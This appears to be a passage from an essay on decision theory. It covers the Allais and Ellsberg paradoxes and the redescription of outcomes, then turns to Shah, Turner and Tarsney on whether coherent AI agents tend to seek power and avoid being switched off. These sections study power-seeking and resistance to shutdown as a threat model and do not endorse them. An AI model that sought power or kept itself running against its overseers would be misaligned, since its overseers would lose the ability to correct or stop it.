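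Elliott is sympathetic to functionalism but thinks Savage's theorem is an awkward basis for it. The theorem assigns probabilities only to sets of states, not to the agent's own acts or to outcomes that depend on them, so we can't use it to find out how likely she thinks she is to take an umbrella or get wet. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, hold that nobody can have degrees of belief about an act while deciding whether to do it. Elliott argues that people can. If so, Savage's probabilities describe only some of an agent's beliefs.

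### Utility as a summary of choices

The Holmes story is not a problem for an economist who treats utility only as a summary of choices. After the blow to his head, the economist can still use the old numbers to predict everything Holmes does, including whether he will rescue Adler, whereas predictions from the numbers that match his new beliefs and desires would be wrong. Zynda's scale and the two probabilities for rain are not problems either, since all of them summarise the same choices. This approach, known as revealed preference, can allow that people have beliefs. As Baccelli describes it, it requires that every psychological concept correspond to some observable pattern of choice.

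The economist also loses our reason for predicting what the agent would do after the forecast. We replaced a probability of 1/2 with one of 0.6, which makes sense only if the 1/2 was her belief about rain. Someone who regards the 1/2 as part of a summary has no reason to think that a forecast would change it and leave the utilities alone. An economist can still guess that it would, and test the guess by watching how the agent bets after different forecasts. But the guess is a new hypothesis about her, and her earlier choices don't support it over the alternative.

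### Agents who often break the axioms

Meacham and Weisberg's complaint that real people don't satisfy the axioms may apply only to the standard theorems. Those theorems describe someone whose beliefs are perfectly coherent and infinitely precise, and who knows every logical truth. In *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, Elliott proves a theorem for people who can make mistakes in logic and have incoherent degrees of belief, and who need to maximise expected utility only over a limited class of gambles. We can still derive their degrees of belief and utilities from their preferences between those gambles. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, also looks for a way to ascribe probabilities to partly irrational people.

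These theorems make functionalism more believable, because people who break the axioms can now count as having beliefs. They are less helpful for prediction. Suppose we use simple bets on the weather to find out that someone gives rain a probability of 0.6. If she maximises expected utility only for simple bets, we can predict her choice between two more of them, but not between two complicated insurance policies. Even if we know exactly what she believes about the risks and how much she wants each outcome, she may combine these beliefs and desires differently when choosing a policy.

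### Starting from beliefs and desires

The arguments so far go from preferences to probabilities and utilities. Someone who already has probabilities and utilities might ask why she should judge her options by their expected utility. A traditional answer is that in a long series of independent choices, the total utility will very probably be close to the sum of the expected utilities. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, finds this unconvincing. A series of choices can be good overall and still contain bad ones, and many important choices come only once. Even a very long series can turn out badly, so we would still need a reason to prefer a high chance of a good total to a small chance of a much better one.

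Easwaran starts instead with dominance, the principle that a rational person ought to prefer an act to any act it dominates. He then adds cases in which a rational person should be indifferent between two acts. If she ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, she ought to prefer A to C.

Using the forecast, we can divide tomorrow into ten equally likely possibilities, six with rain and four with sun, and assume that the ticket is equally good in any weather. A bet on sun pays out in four of the ten. The agent shouldn't care which four, so this bet is as good as one that pays out in four of the rainy possibilities. A bet on rain pays out in those four and two more, so she should bet on rain, and we can conclude this without averaging anything.

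Harder comparisons need a further assumption. Rearranging equally likely possibilities isn't enough to rank a coin toss between utilities of 12 and 0 against a certain utility of 5. If we also assume that moving utility between equally likely possibilities makes an act no better or worse, the coin toss is as good as a certain 6, and so better than 5. Someone who thinks it reasonable to play safe will reject that assumption. Easwaran admits that getting all of expected utility theory takes assumptions about as strong as the usual axioms. But with this approach, someone who rejects one of them can keep everything built before it was added, without having to prove a new representation theorem.

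The method also covers some choices that no utility function can represent. In one of Easwaran's examples, someone entering heaven chooses how good each of infinitely many days will be, on a scale of whole numbers. Plausibly, one sequence of days is better than another if it is higher on all but finitely many days. Given any list of sequences, we can then construct one that is better than all of them, by making its nth day better than the nth day of each of the first n sequences on the list. No assignment of real numbers to the sequences can reproduce this ranking, because any set of real numbers contains a list such that no number in the set is greater than every number on the list.

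To apply this to a particular person, we need to learn her probabilities and utilities from something other than her preferences between acts. We could start with how her beliefs relate to one another, which Elliott, in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, calls the epistemic approach to measuring belief. Even if we have the right numbers, we can infer from Easwaran's theory only which bet she ought to prefer. Suppose the chance of rain is 60%, and a winning ticket is worth twice as much to her if it is sunny. She ought to bet on sun, but she may still bet on rain out of habit.

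## People who violate the axioms: the Allais and Ellsberg choices

Some people make choices that don't maximise expected utility under any assignment of utilities, and still like those choices after thinking them over. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais gave Savage two such choices over lunch. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (2020), Savage's answers violated P2, one of his own postulates.

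### Allais's two choices

In a common version with dollar prizes, you first choose between A and B:

- A: $1 million for sure.
- B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

Then you choose between C and D:

- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Many people take A because they don't want to risk a sure fortune, and D because 10% feels much like 11% and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If these people maximise expected utility, then:

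- A over B: u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).
- D over C: 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other whatever the three numbers are, so a dislike of risk can't explain the choices if it only affects the utilities. Savage made the conflict visible by turning the gambles into a lottery with 100 tickets. With our prizes, which are twice his, it looks like this:

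| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On tickets 12 to 100, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Independence and P2 both require us to ignore the tickets on which the two options in a pair pay the same, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

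### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow, in unknown proportion. You will draw one ball. You first choose between betting on red and betting on black, and then between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow".

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | nothing | nothing |
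| Black | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| Red or yellow | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| Black or yellow | nothing | $100 | $100 |

The typical choices are red and "black or yellow", the two bets with known odds. Suppose someone who makes them has probabilities for the three colours and would rather have $100 than nothing. Then:

- Red over black: P(red) > P(black).
- "Black or yellow" over "red or yellow": P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red).

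The yellow column has the same role as tickets 12 to 100 in Allais's problem. Both bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, so by the sure-thing principle yellow shouldn't affect the choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't apply here, because nobody has stated the chance of black. Ellsberg's choices therefore conflict only with Savage's theorem, while Allais's conflict with both.

Neither pair of choices leaves the chooser with a dominated result, so no one can argue her out of them by pointing to money she has thrown away. In Ellsberg's problem, if one ball decides both bets, red and "black or yellow" together pay exactly $100 whatever its colour, and so do the two bets she turned down. In Allais's problem, A and D together pay the same on every ticket as B and C together.

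### How many people choose this way

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 9,152 pairs of answers from 83 experiments. The largest experiments were Huck and Müller's, which used a representative sample of the Dutch population as well as students:

| Huck and Müller's groups | People | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch sample, imaginary millions | 401 | 34% | 16% |
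| Dutch sample, imaginary prizes up to about $28 | 501 | 15% | 6% |
| Dutch sample, real prizes up to about $28 | 524 | 19% | 7% |
| Students, imaginary prizes up to about $28 | 79 | 5% | 0% |
| Students, real prizes up to about $28 | 74 | 7% | 1% |

Choosing B and C violates independence, as choosing A and D does. Counting both patterns, about half of the people offered hypothetical millions violated it. People choosing by coin toss would also violate it half the time, but they would choose B and C as often as A and D, and the people in the experiment did not.

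Small prizes seem to make people more consistent, and economists have often hoped that large real prizes would too. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) tested this with 955 students in Nairobi in *How Real is Hypothetical?*. Their low prizes were 100 and 500 Kenyan shillings, in place of Allais's $1 million and $5 million. The high prizes were a hundred times larger, and the top one, about $400, was several months' income for most participants. Students playing for real money made only one choice each, because paying for one of two choices at random would have made A's payoff uncertain.

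| Real prizes | Chose A over B | Chose C over D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 points |
| High | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 points |

If everyone maximised expected utility, the shares choosing A and C would be equal, apart from sampling error and ties. With high prizes, the gap between them means that at least roughly a quarter of these students would have chosen A and D if they had faced both pairs. So the larger stakes made the violations more common. The experiment can't identify which individuals violated the axiom, but in a separate group of 159 who answered both questions about imaginary high prizes, 38% chose A and D and 7.5% chose B and C.

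Gneezy and colleagues point out that the main rivals to expected utility allow for this effect of stakes. One of them, rank-dependent utility, replaces probabilities with decision weights. Suppose a woman gives a 10% chance of the best prize a weight of 0.2, an 11% chance 0.21 and a 99% chance 0.95. Her utility is 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million. She values A at 1 and B at 0.2 × 1.2 + (0.95 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.99, so she takes A. She values C at 0.21 and D at 0.24, so she takes D. If the prizes are $1 and $5 instead, and $5 has four times the utility of $1 for her, she takes B and D. Those choices fit expected utility, although she weighs probabilities as before. Consistent answers at low stakes are therefore weak evidence that someone obeys independence.

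### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

Blavatskyy and colleagues call the Allais paradox fragile. It depends partly on how the experimenter describes the gambles. In a 1989 experiment by John Conlisk with hypothetical prizes in the millions, 44% of 236 people chose A and D. When Conlisk presented the gambles in three steps to another 212 people, 11% chose A and D, and 17% chose B and C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that it makes no difference whether the odds come from one draw or several, but it evidently made a difference to many of these people.

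The way the odds change matters too. To get B from A, Allais took 11 points of probability away from the middle prize and gave ten of them to the top prize and one to nothing. Experiments that divide the points evenly tend to produce the reverse pattern. In one, which Blavatskyy (2013) reports in *The reverse Allais paradox*, 70 subjects could take the middle prize for sure or a gamble with a 25% chance of the top prize, a 50% chance of the middle one and a 25% chance of nothing. B and C were chosen by 44% of them, significantly more than the 4% who made Allais's choices of A and D. The direction of the violations can fairly be called fragile, but violations were still common, and only about half of these subjects chose consistently with expected utility.

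Some of the violations may be slips. Most of the debate about this concerns a related problem. People choose between a sure sum and a chance of a larger one, then between the same two prizes with both probabilities cut in the same proportion. Cutting the probabilities to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, so a random slip can more easily reverse the choice. Expected-utility maximisers who prefer the sure sum but sometimes slip will choose it more often than its scaled-down version. McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) asked people to value the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic violation.

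Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that slips of this kind can shrink a majority towards half but can't turn it into a minority. In 41% of 143 earlier experiments, a majority took the sure sum but a majority rejected its scaled-down version. In 7% the majorities reversed the other way. Slips can still reverse a majority if they are much more common in one pair than in the other. If two thirds of people prefer the sure sum and always take it, but pick at random in the scaled-down pair, only a third will choose the scaled-down version. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that if we allow for slips this uneven, we can hardly ever reject expected utility, even with simulated people who clearly violate it. They also concede that the result depends on which prizes and odds are tested. In McGranaghan and colleagues'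 own experiments, which used a wider range of both, each kind of reversal occurred 10% of the time.

These slips are less of a problem for Allais's original choices. As shown above, A's expected utility minus B's is 0.11u(1) − 0.10u(5) − 0.01u(0), and C's minus D's is the same. If slips depend only on that difference, they should be equally common in both pairs.

*What I Disbelieve* (2026) cites Oechssler and Roomets's review of 40 Ellsberg experiments, in which slightly more than half of the subjects avoided the unknown odds. In the paper's own experiments, which measured how strongly people disbelieved each possibility, only 6.4% showed such an aversion. The paper suggests that the usual result may be an artefact of the usual set-up. Another explanation is that people dislike betting on black even though they don't think it less likely than red, which a question about disbelief wouldn't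 detect.

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) had 154 people divide money between three assets in a problem structured like Ellsberg's, where only one of three states had a known probability, one third. Nobody's choices fitted expected utility exactly. On average people were mildly averse to the unknown odds, but individuals varied widely. A model that allows for an attitude to unknown odds was a better fit for 43% of them, while 45% came closer to treating the three states as equally likely.

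### Savage changes his mind

Savage's immediate answers to Allais were A and D, and he admitted in his book that he still felt drawn to them. But then he looked at the ticket table and saw that his choice would make no difference if he drew one of tickets 12 to 100, so he considered only tickets 1 to 11. He found that he wouldn't give up the smaller prize for ten chances in eleven of the larger one. He therefore kept A and switched from D to C, and thought he had "corrected an error".

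Savage compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the new total, $2,228.41, seems hardly any more. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage answered a simpler question about what he wanted, and the answer settled both choices. He didn't start from the premise that rationality requires P2 and then force his preferences to obey it. They think this is a coherent way to correct an error, but it doesn't let an economist infer from someone's inconsistent choices what she "really" prefers. Another person who began with A and D might look at the same eleven tickets, decide to take the gamble, and end up with B and D. A third might keep A and D however long she reflected. Savage accepted that such a person would have to abandon or modify the sure-thing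 principle.

### What the violations refute

The experiments refute the empirical claim that people's preferences meet the axioms when the outcomes are sums of money. The theorems are conditional, so preferences that violate the axioms are not counterexamples to them. In fact, we used the easy direction of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to show that no utility function fits the choices A and D.

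Expected utility theory was a poor approximation for predicting the choices of the 159 students in Nairobi who answered both questions. It implies that a student who chose A would also choose C, but four out of five such students chose D. Across the whole group, the theory's predictions of the second choice from the first were right 54% of the time, whereas guessing D for everyone was right 83% of the time. The theory predicts better when the prizes are small, but so would guessing D for everyone, because most people then choose B and D.

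### Nothing, after giving up a sure million

There is another way to defend the axioms. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 has nothing, and also knows that she gave up a sure million. Someone who takes D and draws it has nothing, but never had a sure million to give up. If these are different outcomes, we can give them different utilities, such as −2 for nothing after giving up a sure million and 0 for plain nothing. With 1 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million, we get:

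| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.99 |
| C | 0.11 × 1 = 0.11 |
| D | 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12 |

Choosing A and D now maximises expected utility. The same method works for Ellsberg's urn if losing a bet with unknown odds is worse than losing one with known odds. For example, each colour could have a probability of 1/3, with a utility of 1 for winning, 0 for losing at known odds and −0.3 for losing at unknown odds. The expected utility is then 0.33 for red and 0.13 for black, and 0.67 for "black or yellow" and 0.57 for "red or yellow".

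Counting regret as part of the outcome seems to describe some people well. Many of us would feel dreadful about losing a sure million, and it would be odd to leave that feeling out. But it is hard to know when to stop adding such feelings. Savage's example is a pilot who risks his life in a stunt, apparently for nothing. If he needs to convince his colleagues of his courage, the stunt serves as advertising. If he needs to prove his courage to himself, the stunt looks the same, and we can still reconcile it with the theory, though less convincingly.

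If we redescribe outcomes finely enough, the axioms no longer exclude anything. Filipović credits this objection to Broome in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a cherry, a cherry to a banana, and a banana to an apple. The cycle disappears if an apple chosen over a cherry is a different outcome from an apple turned down for a banana. We can then give every fruit she chooses a utility of 1 and every fruit she turns down a utility of 0. The same method works for any set of choices between pairs, and in the extreme case, where an outcome is an agent's whole history, it works for any behaviour.

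This problem matters especially to Dreier because he hopes that decision theory can explain much of what practical rationality is, and axioms that exclude nothing can't explain it. His hope is in the tradition of David Hume, who held that reason doesn't tell us what to want.

### Two ways to stop

Broome himself counts two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A painful regret plausibly meets this condition, but having turned down a banana instead of a cherry usually doesn't, so the person choosing fruit is still inconsistent. This rule gives sensible verdicts, but we must decide which preferences are reasonable before we can apply the axioms, and a follower of Hume can't accept that.

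The obvious alternative is to ask the agent which differences matter to her. Suppose a woman chooses A and D and says she would never forgive herself for losing a sure million. For her, we should probably list winning nothing after giving up a sure million as a separate outcome from simply winning nothing. Savage also chose A and D but concluded that he had made a mistake, so it seems better to leave his outcomes as they were. Her answer may be mistaken, or an excuse she thought of afterwards, but because she and Savage made the same choices, we have no other reason to treat them differently.

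So we can't apply either limit from behaviour alone. Broome's requires a judgement about what is reasonable, and the alternative requires a report of what someone cares about. We can't even offer her a direct choice between winning nothing after giving up a sure million and winning nothing when no sure million was available, because in any one choice a sure million is either available or not. The theorems nevertheless require her to have preferences between lotteries that contain both outcomes, much as Savage's theorem requires preferences between acts that nobody could perform.

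Behaviour can still count against a redescription if we fix the redescription in advance. Suppose we say the only extra detail that matters is having given up a *sure* million. We can then add the same small chance of nothing to A and to B, so that neither is certain. If she still prefers the altered A to the altered B, and D to C, our redescription has failed. We could respond by adding "nothing, after giving up an almost sure million" to the list of outcomes, and we could keep adding outcomes in this way whatever she chose.

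## A robot that twitches at random: fitting a utility function to any behaviour

Hardly any behaviour breaks the axioms if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, as in the defence of Allais's choosers. In 2018 Rohin Shah used this fact against a popular coherence argument about advanced AI. The argument is that a system much more intelligent than we are won't accept dominated results that we can spot, so it will look to us like an expected-utility maximiser. Such maximisers are dangerous, on this argument, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off.

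Shah grants that the system will look like an expected-utility maximiser, but so will everything else, including a robot that does nothing but twitch.

### One point for doing what it does

A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes after each possible history. For any policy, we can define U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent's total utility is the sum of U over all steps.

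A robot runs for two steps and twitches left or right at each. It twitches left first and then right. If something had made it twitch right first, it would have twitched left second.

| Twitches | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Left, left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot does the first of these, which has the highest total. The function also fits what the robot would have done after a wrong start, since "right, left" beats "right, right". The robot may have to act in three situations, with two actions available in each, so it has 2³ = 8 possible policies, and the same recipe produces a utility function for each. The recipe still works if the world responds unpredictably, because following the policy earns a point at each step whatever happens.

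The recipe needs a correction if a run can end early. Suppose a run has up to three steps and the robot's policy is to twitch right at the first, which breaks it. It then earns only one point. Twitching left would lose that point but could earn two later, so the policy no longer maximises U. A co-author of an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed this out to Shah. The remedy in that paper is to give no points after the first departure from the policy, so twitching left would earn nothing.

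This has a small drawback, because after a wrong start every continuation scores zero and the function no longer singles out what the robot would do next. We can avoid this by making each step worth more than all later steps together, for example 4, 2 and 1 points. Twitching right first and then breaking earns 4 points, while twitching left first earns at most 3.

If a random number generator drives the robot's motors, no rule of the form "after this history, twitch left" describes its behaviour. We can fit a utility function anyway by counting the generator's output as part of the history, which makes each twitch predictable, or by giving every history the same utility, which makes all policies equally good. An expected-utility maximiser can toss a coin between two actions only if they are tied for best, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of theirs.

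Shah's robot doesn't want anything, and the utility function is fitted to whatever it does. If the robot breaks down on a Tuesday, the function gives the highest utility to breaking down on that Tuesday. One reader named this the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Some readers later replied that a twitching robot could be dangerous, since it would have reason to protect its power supply so that it could go on twitching, but they were describing a robot that wants to twitch as much as possible.

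Behaviour is goal-directed if it reliably steers towards certain future outcomes. The term has no agreed formal definition, but the robot's twitching clearly doesn't qualify. Shah concludes that we can't infer that a system has goals, or that it is dangerous, from the fact alone that some utility function fits it.

The robot isn't intelligent, and the argument was about intelligent systems. But Shah argues that a system could predict the world very well and not use its predictions when it acts. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about the people who build AI systems.

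Utility functions over actions can also fit systems that people would want to build. A trading program could, for example, copy what a ruthless profit-maximiser would do whenever that is legal, and make no trade otherwise. If we give 1 point for each action that follows this rule, the program maximises expected utility. It would also make a lot of money, but it wouldn't break the law to make more.

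### What is left of the theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can exclude some preferences even though every policy fits some utility function, because the theorem is about rankings of lotteries, and a policy reveals very little about those. In a world without chance, we learn only that the robot ended up with "left, right" when three other histories were available. The theorem requires the robot to rank all lotteries over the four histories. For example, it must rank a coin toss between "left, left" and "right, right" against "right, left" for sure. The table implies that the coin toss is worse, with an average of 0.5 against 1. We could instead have given "left, right" 100 points, "left, left" 30, "right, right" 7 and "right, left" 0. Those numbers fit the robot's behaviour equally well, but they make the coin toss better.

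An agent that actually chooses between such lotteries can violate independence. For example, it might prefer "left, right" to "left, left" but reverse that preference when each is mixed with a 50% chance of "right, right". No assignment of utilities to the four histories then fits its choices.

Adding chance to the robot's surroundings doesn't give us a test of this kind. We can detect a violation of independence only if the same outcome appears in several lotteries, as $1 million does in Allais's. If outcomes include the agent's actions, the lottery that follows a left twitch shares no outcome with the lottery that follows a right one.

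Every course of action maximises some utility function, but if we keep the list of outcomes fixed, some sets of preferences between lotteries can't be represented by the expected value of any utility function. The theorem therefore rules out some preferences, though it isn't much use for predicting behaviour. Even if we knew that an agent satisfied all the axioms for lotteries over histories, we wouldn't know which way it would twitch.

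### Shuffling the utilities

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, made this last point precise. He asked what we should expect an agent to do if all we know about its preferences is that they satisfy the axioms. His answer depends on what the preferences are about.

Suppose a robot has one arm, which hangs in the middle. The robot first decides whether to cut the power to the arm. It then sends ten signals, each "left" or "right". If the power is on, the arm swings to that side. Otherwise it stays in the middle. A camera records the arm's position after each signal.

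Suppose the robot cares only about whether the arm ends up in the middle, on the left or on the right. If a utility function gives these outcomes three different numbers, there are six ways to assign those numbers to the outcomes, and each outcome is best in two of them. The robot can get the arm to the middle only by cutting the power, and to the left or right only by leaving it on, so four of the six assignments favour leaving it on.

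The axioms don't mention any outcome by name. If we take preferences that satisfy them and swap the outcomes around, the new preferences satisfy them too. The same shares therefore hold for preference relations as for utility functions, and we can compare different kinds of outcome by counting:

| What the robot has preferences about | Outcomes with power off | Outcomes with power on | Share of shuffles that favour leaving it on |
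|---|---|---|---|
| The arm's final position | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Everything the camera records | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024/1,025 |
| Every signal sent and everything the camera records | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the robot can still send 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences of signals after cutting the power. None of them moves the arm, but each produces a different history, and the robot may prefer some histories to others. Any utility function that favours leaving the power on can be turned into one that favours cutting it by reassigning the same utilities to different histories. Turner concludes that we can't infer anything about what an agent will do from the fact that its preferences over histories of actions and observations satisfy the axioms, and that the best policies for such preferences will mostly look like random twitching. If the preferences are about states of the world, satisfying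 the axioms is some evidence that the agent will stay switched on and keep its options open.

The evidence depends on an assumption about which preferences are typical. We can treat a share of 2/3 as a probability of 2/3 only if we think all the shuffled versions are equally likely. Someone testing an emergency stop wants the arm to hang still, but most other people who buy a robot arm want it to move. Turner acknowledges that the goals people give to machines aren't drawn at random, though he thinks we can learn a lot about the underlying pressures from the counting.

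We also need to know what agents that violate the axioms would do. Suppose they leave the power on half the time, agents that satisfy the axioms leave it on two thirds of the time, and we start out thinking the robot is equally likely to be either kind. Learning that it satisfies the axioms then raises the probability that it leaves the power on from 7/12 to 2/3. If both kinds left the power on two thirds of the time, learning this would not change the probability.

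*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a theorem of this kind for Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. It shows that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power over it. Shah co-wrote the paper, and it doesn't conflict with his essay, because the theorem makes assumptions about rewards and environments that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't contain.

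### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a version of this result with weaker assumptions. In his model an agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. At each point some set of lotteries over outcomes is still within its reach. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function comes from a random draw that meets three conditions:

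- It is symmetric: any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as the same utilities in a different order.
- It is regular, so no region of possible utility functions has probability zero if it has any volume.
- The chance that all outcomes get the same utility is zero.

These conditions are meant to express ignorance about what the agent wants. Tarsney then asks when such an agent is more likely to choose the option that gives it more power, meaning more lotteries available to it. If one option offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to take it. If the option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it, and would even accept a small risk of something bad to get it.

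In real life, the possible outcomes of one option seldom include all those of another. In our example, the unpowered arm always ends up in the middle, where the powered arm never does. Tarsney deals with such cases by relabelling outcomes. If we swap "middle" and "left", the unpowered arm's only position becomes one of the powered arm's two. In general, this comparison guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to take the more powerful option as the other. Here it is strictly more likely to do so, with probability 2/3 whatever the details of the draw.

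Tarsney also proves that no notion of power can rank all pairs of options in a way that predicts what random agents will do. His counterexample has three possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. The other option lets the agent choose one outcome to have probability 3/5, leaving the other two with probability 1/5 each.

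| Agent | Rule one out | Pick a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: utilities 1, 1 and 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please: utilities 1, 0 and 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An easily pleased agent wants protection from the worst outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the best. The three conditions allow some draws that nearly always produce the first kind of agent and others that nearly always produce the second. To predict the choice, we need to know something about where the agent's goals come from.

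The results are more informative about an agent that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than that. Something close to absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless getting it requires a large sacrifice or the agent's prospects are already good. Tarsney thinks we may be able to predict little in a world where many agents limit one another's power.

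He calls expected-utility maximisation a substantive assumption and is sceptical of the usual argument that optimisation will produce it. He also doesn't claim that real AI systems have anything like random goals. Others are more critical of the whole approach. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines several of the earlier theorems and, by Tarsney's account, finds nothing in them that strongly supports fears of catastrophe.

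Tarsney suggests that preferences about one's own actions might not change much, because an aversion to seeking power is presumably as likely as a fondness for it. This seems right if such preferences only add to or subtract from the value of the outcome. Suppose our robot gets utility from the arm's final position, plus or minus a random amount for the act of cutting the power. It will still leave the power on at least half the time, and usually more. But if its utility can depend in any way on the whole sequence of signals, the last row of Turner's table applies, and leaving the power on no longer has any advantage.

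### Rewiring the robot

Several critics think Shah's construction works only because he tells us so little about the robot. One objected that the construction is much less convincing once we specify how a system would behave under other conditions, which we can often find out in practice.

Suppose we swap the wires of the robot arm, so that the command "left" moves it right, and tell the robot. One robot keeps sending "left", so its arm now goes right. Another switches to "right", so its arm still goes left. If utilities attach only to the arm's position, we can fit a utility function to the second robot. We can fit one to the first only if it is indifferent between the two positions, because it chose left over right before the swap and right over left after it. The rewiring also gives us evidence about goals, since the second robot looks as though it is trying to get the arm to the left.

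The test depends on our attaching utilities to positions. If we attach them to signals, the first robot fits perfectly. So we need both the extra observations and a restriction on what counts as an outcome. For many systems the restriction is easy to justify. The same critic mentions a bacterium swimming in search of food. It has a limited supply of energy, and we can ask whether it uses that energy efficiently. It might not, so the hypothesis that it maximises something can be tested.

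Shah agrees with all of this. He adds that the argument he was attacking is about a future AI system, and all we know about that system is that it is intelligent. He asks how anyone could infer from that alone how it would behave under other conditions.

### Look-up tables and short programs

Another reply is that most policies are too complicated for any real machine to follow. A robot with two actions and 300 steps could be in any of 2³⁰⁰ − 1 situations, even if it observes only its own past actions. That is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store an arbitrary table with an entry for each situation. A real machine's policy must come from something much more compact than such a table, and one compact way to produce complicated behaviour is to have a simple goal and work out how to reach it.

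This is a good reason not to take Turner's last row as a forecast. The row gives equal weight to all shuffled utility functions, and nearly all of them would need such a table. But policies can be simple without serving any goal. "Always twitch left" is about as short as a program can be, and a robot needs only a random number generator and a few wires to twitch at random. To infer goals from simplicity, we also need to know that the system does something difficult, such as winning at chess, which is hard to do with a short list of fixed responses.

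Ronny Fernandez used the same idea to define goal-directedness in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019). He calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection. On his definition, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected-utility maximiser. A program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict the twitching robot just as accurately as one that models the entire universe and then picks whichever action leads to what the robot in fact does, and it would be shorter. We predict a chess program much better by asking which move would help it win than by tracing its code by hand. Fernandez expects that the best way to predict most systems more intelligent than us will be to treat them as maximisers, or something close.

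Shah had proposed a similar account, and he thinks it explains why we see goals in some things and not in others, but he doubts that it can support a warning about AI. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, yet that gives them no reason to worry about a laptop taking over the world. This seems a fair objection to a definition that depends on what an observer finds convenient, but less so to the one about shortest programs, which doesn't depend on the observer. A reader raised a practical difficulty with both definitions. To check whether a proposed AI system is best modelled as a maximiser, we would have to work out how it behaves, and by then we could see directly whether it deceives people.

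*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it is optimal for that goal. In the standard example, a mouse in a maze has the goal of eating cheese if it keeps moving towards the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether its goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or not being hungry. If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good for getting it, so we can't tell a mouse that wanders at random from one that is looking for cheese. With two mice that react to each other, the calculation soon becomes intractable.

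They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. We can accept this and still distinguish the two robots with the swapped wires. The descriptions "it wants the arm on the left" and "it wants the arm on the left before noon" may fit the second robot equally well until we test it in the afternoon, but neither fits the first.

### Pressure to reform

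The AI researcher Katja Grace disagrees with Shah about what follows from his construction. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she accepts that any behaviour could belong to a coherent agent, meaning one whose preferences satisfy the axioms. But she argues that this shows only that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour. It may still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others.

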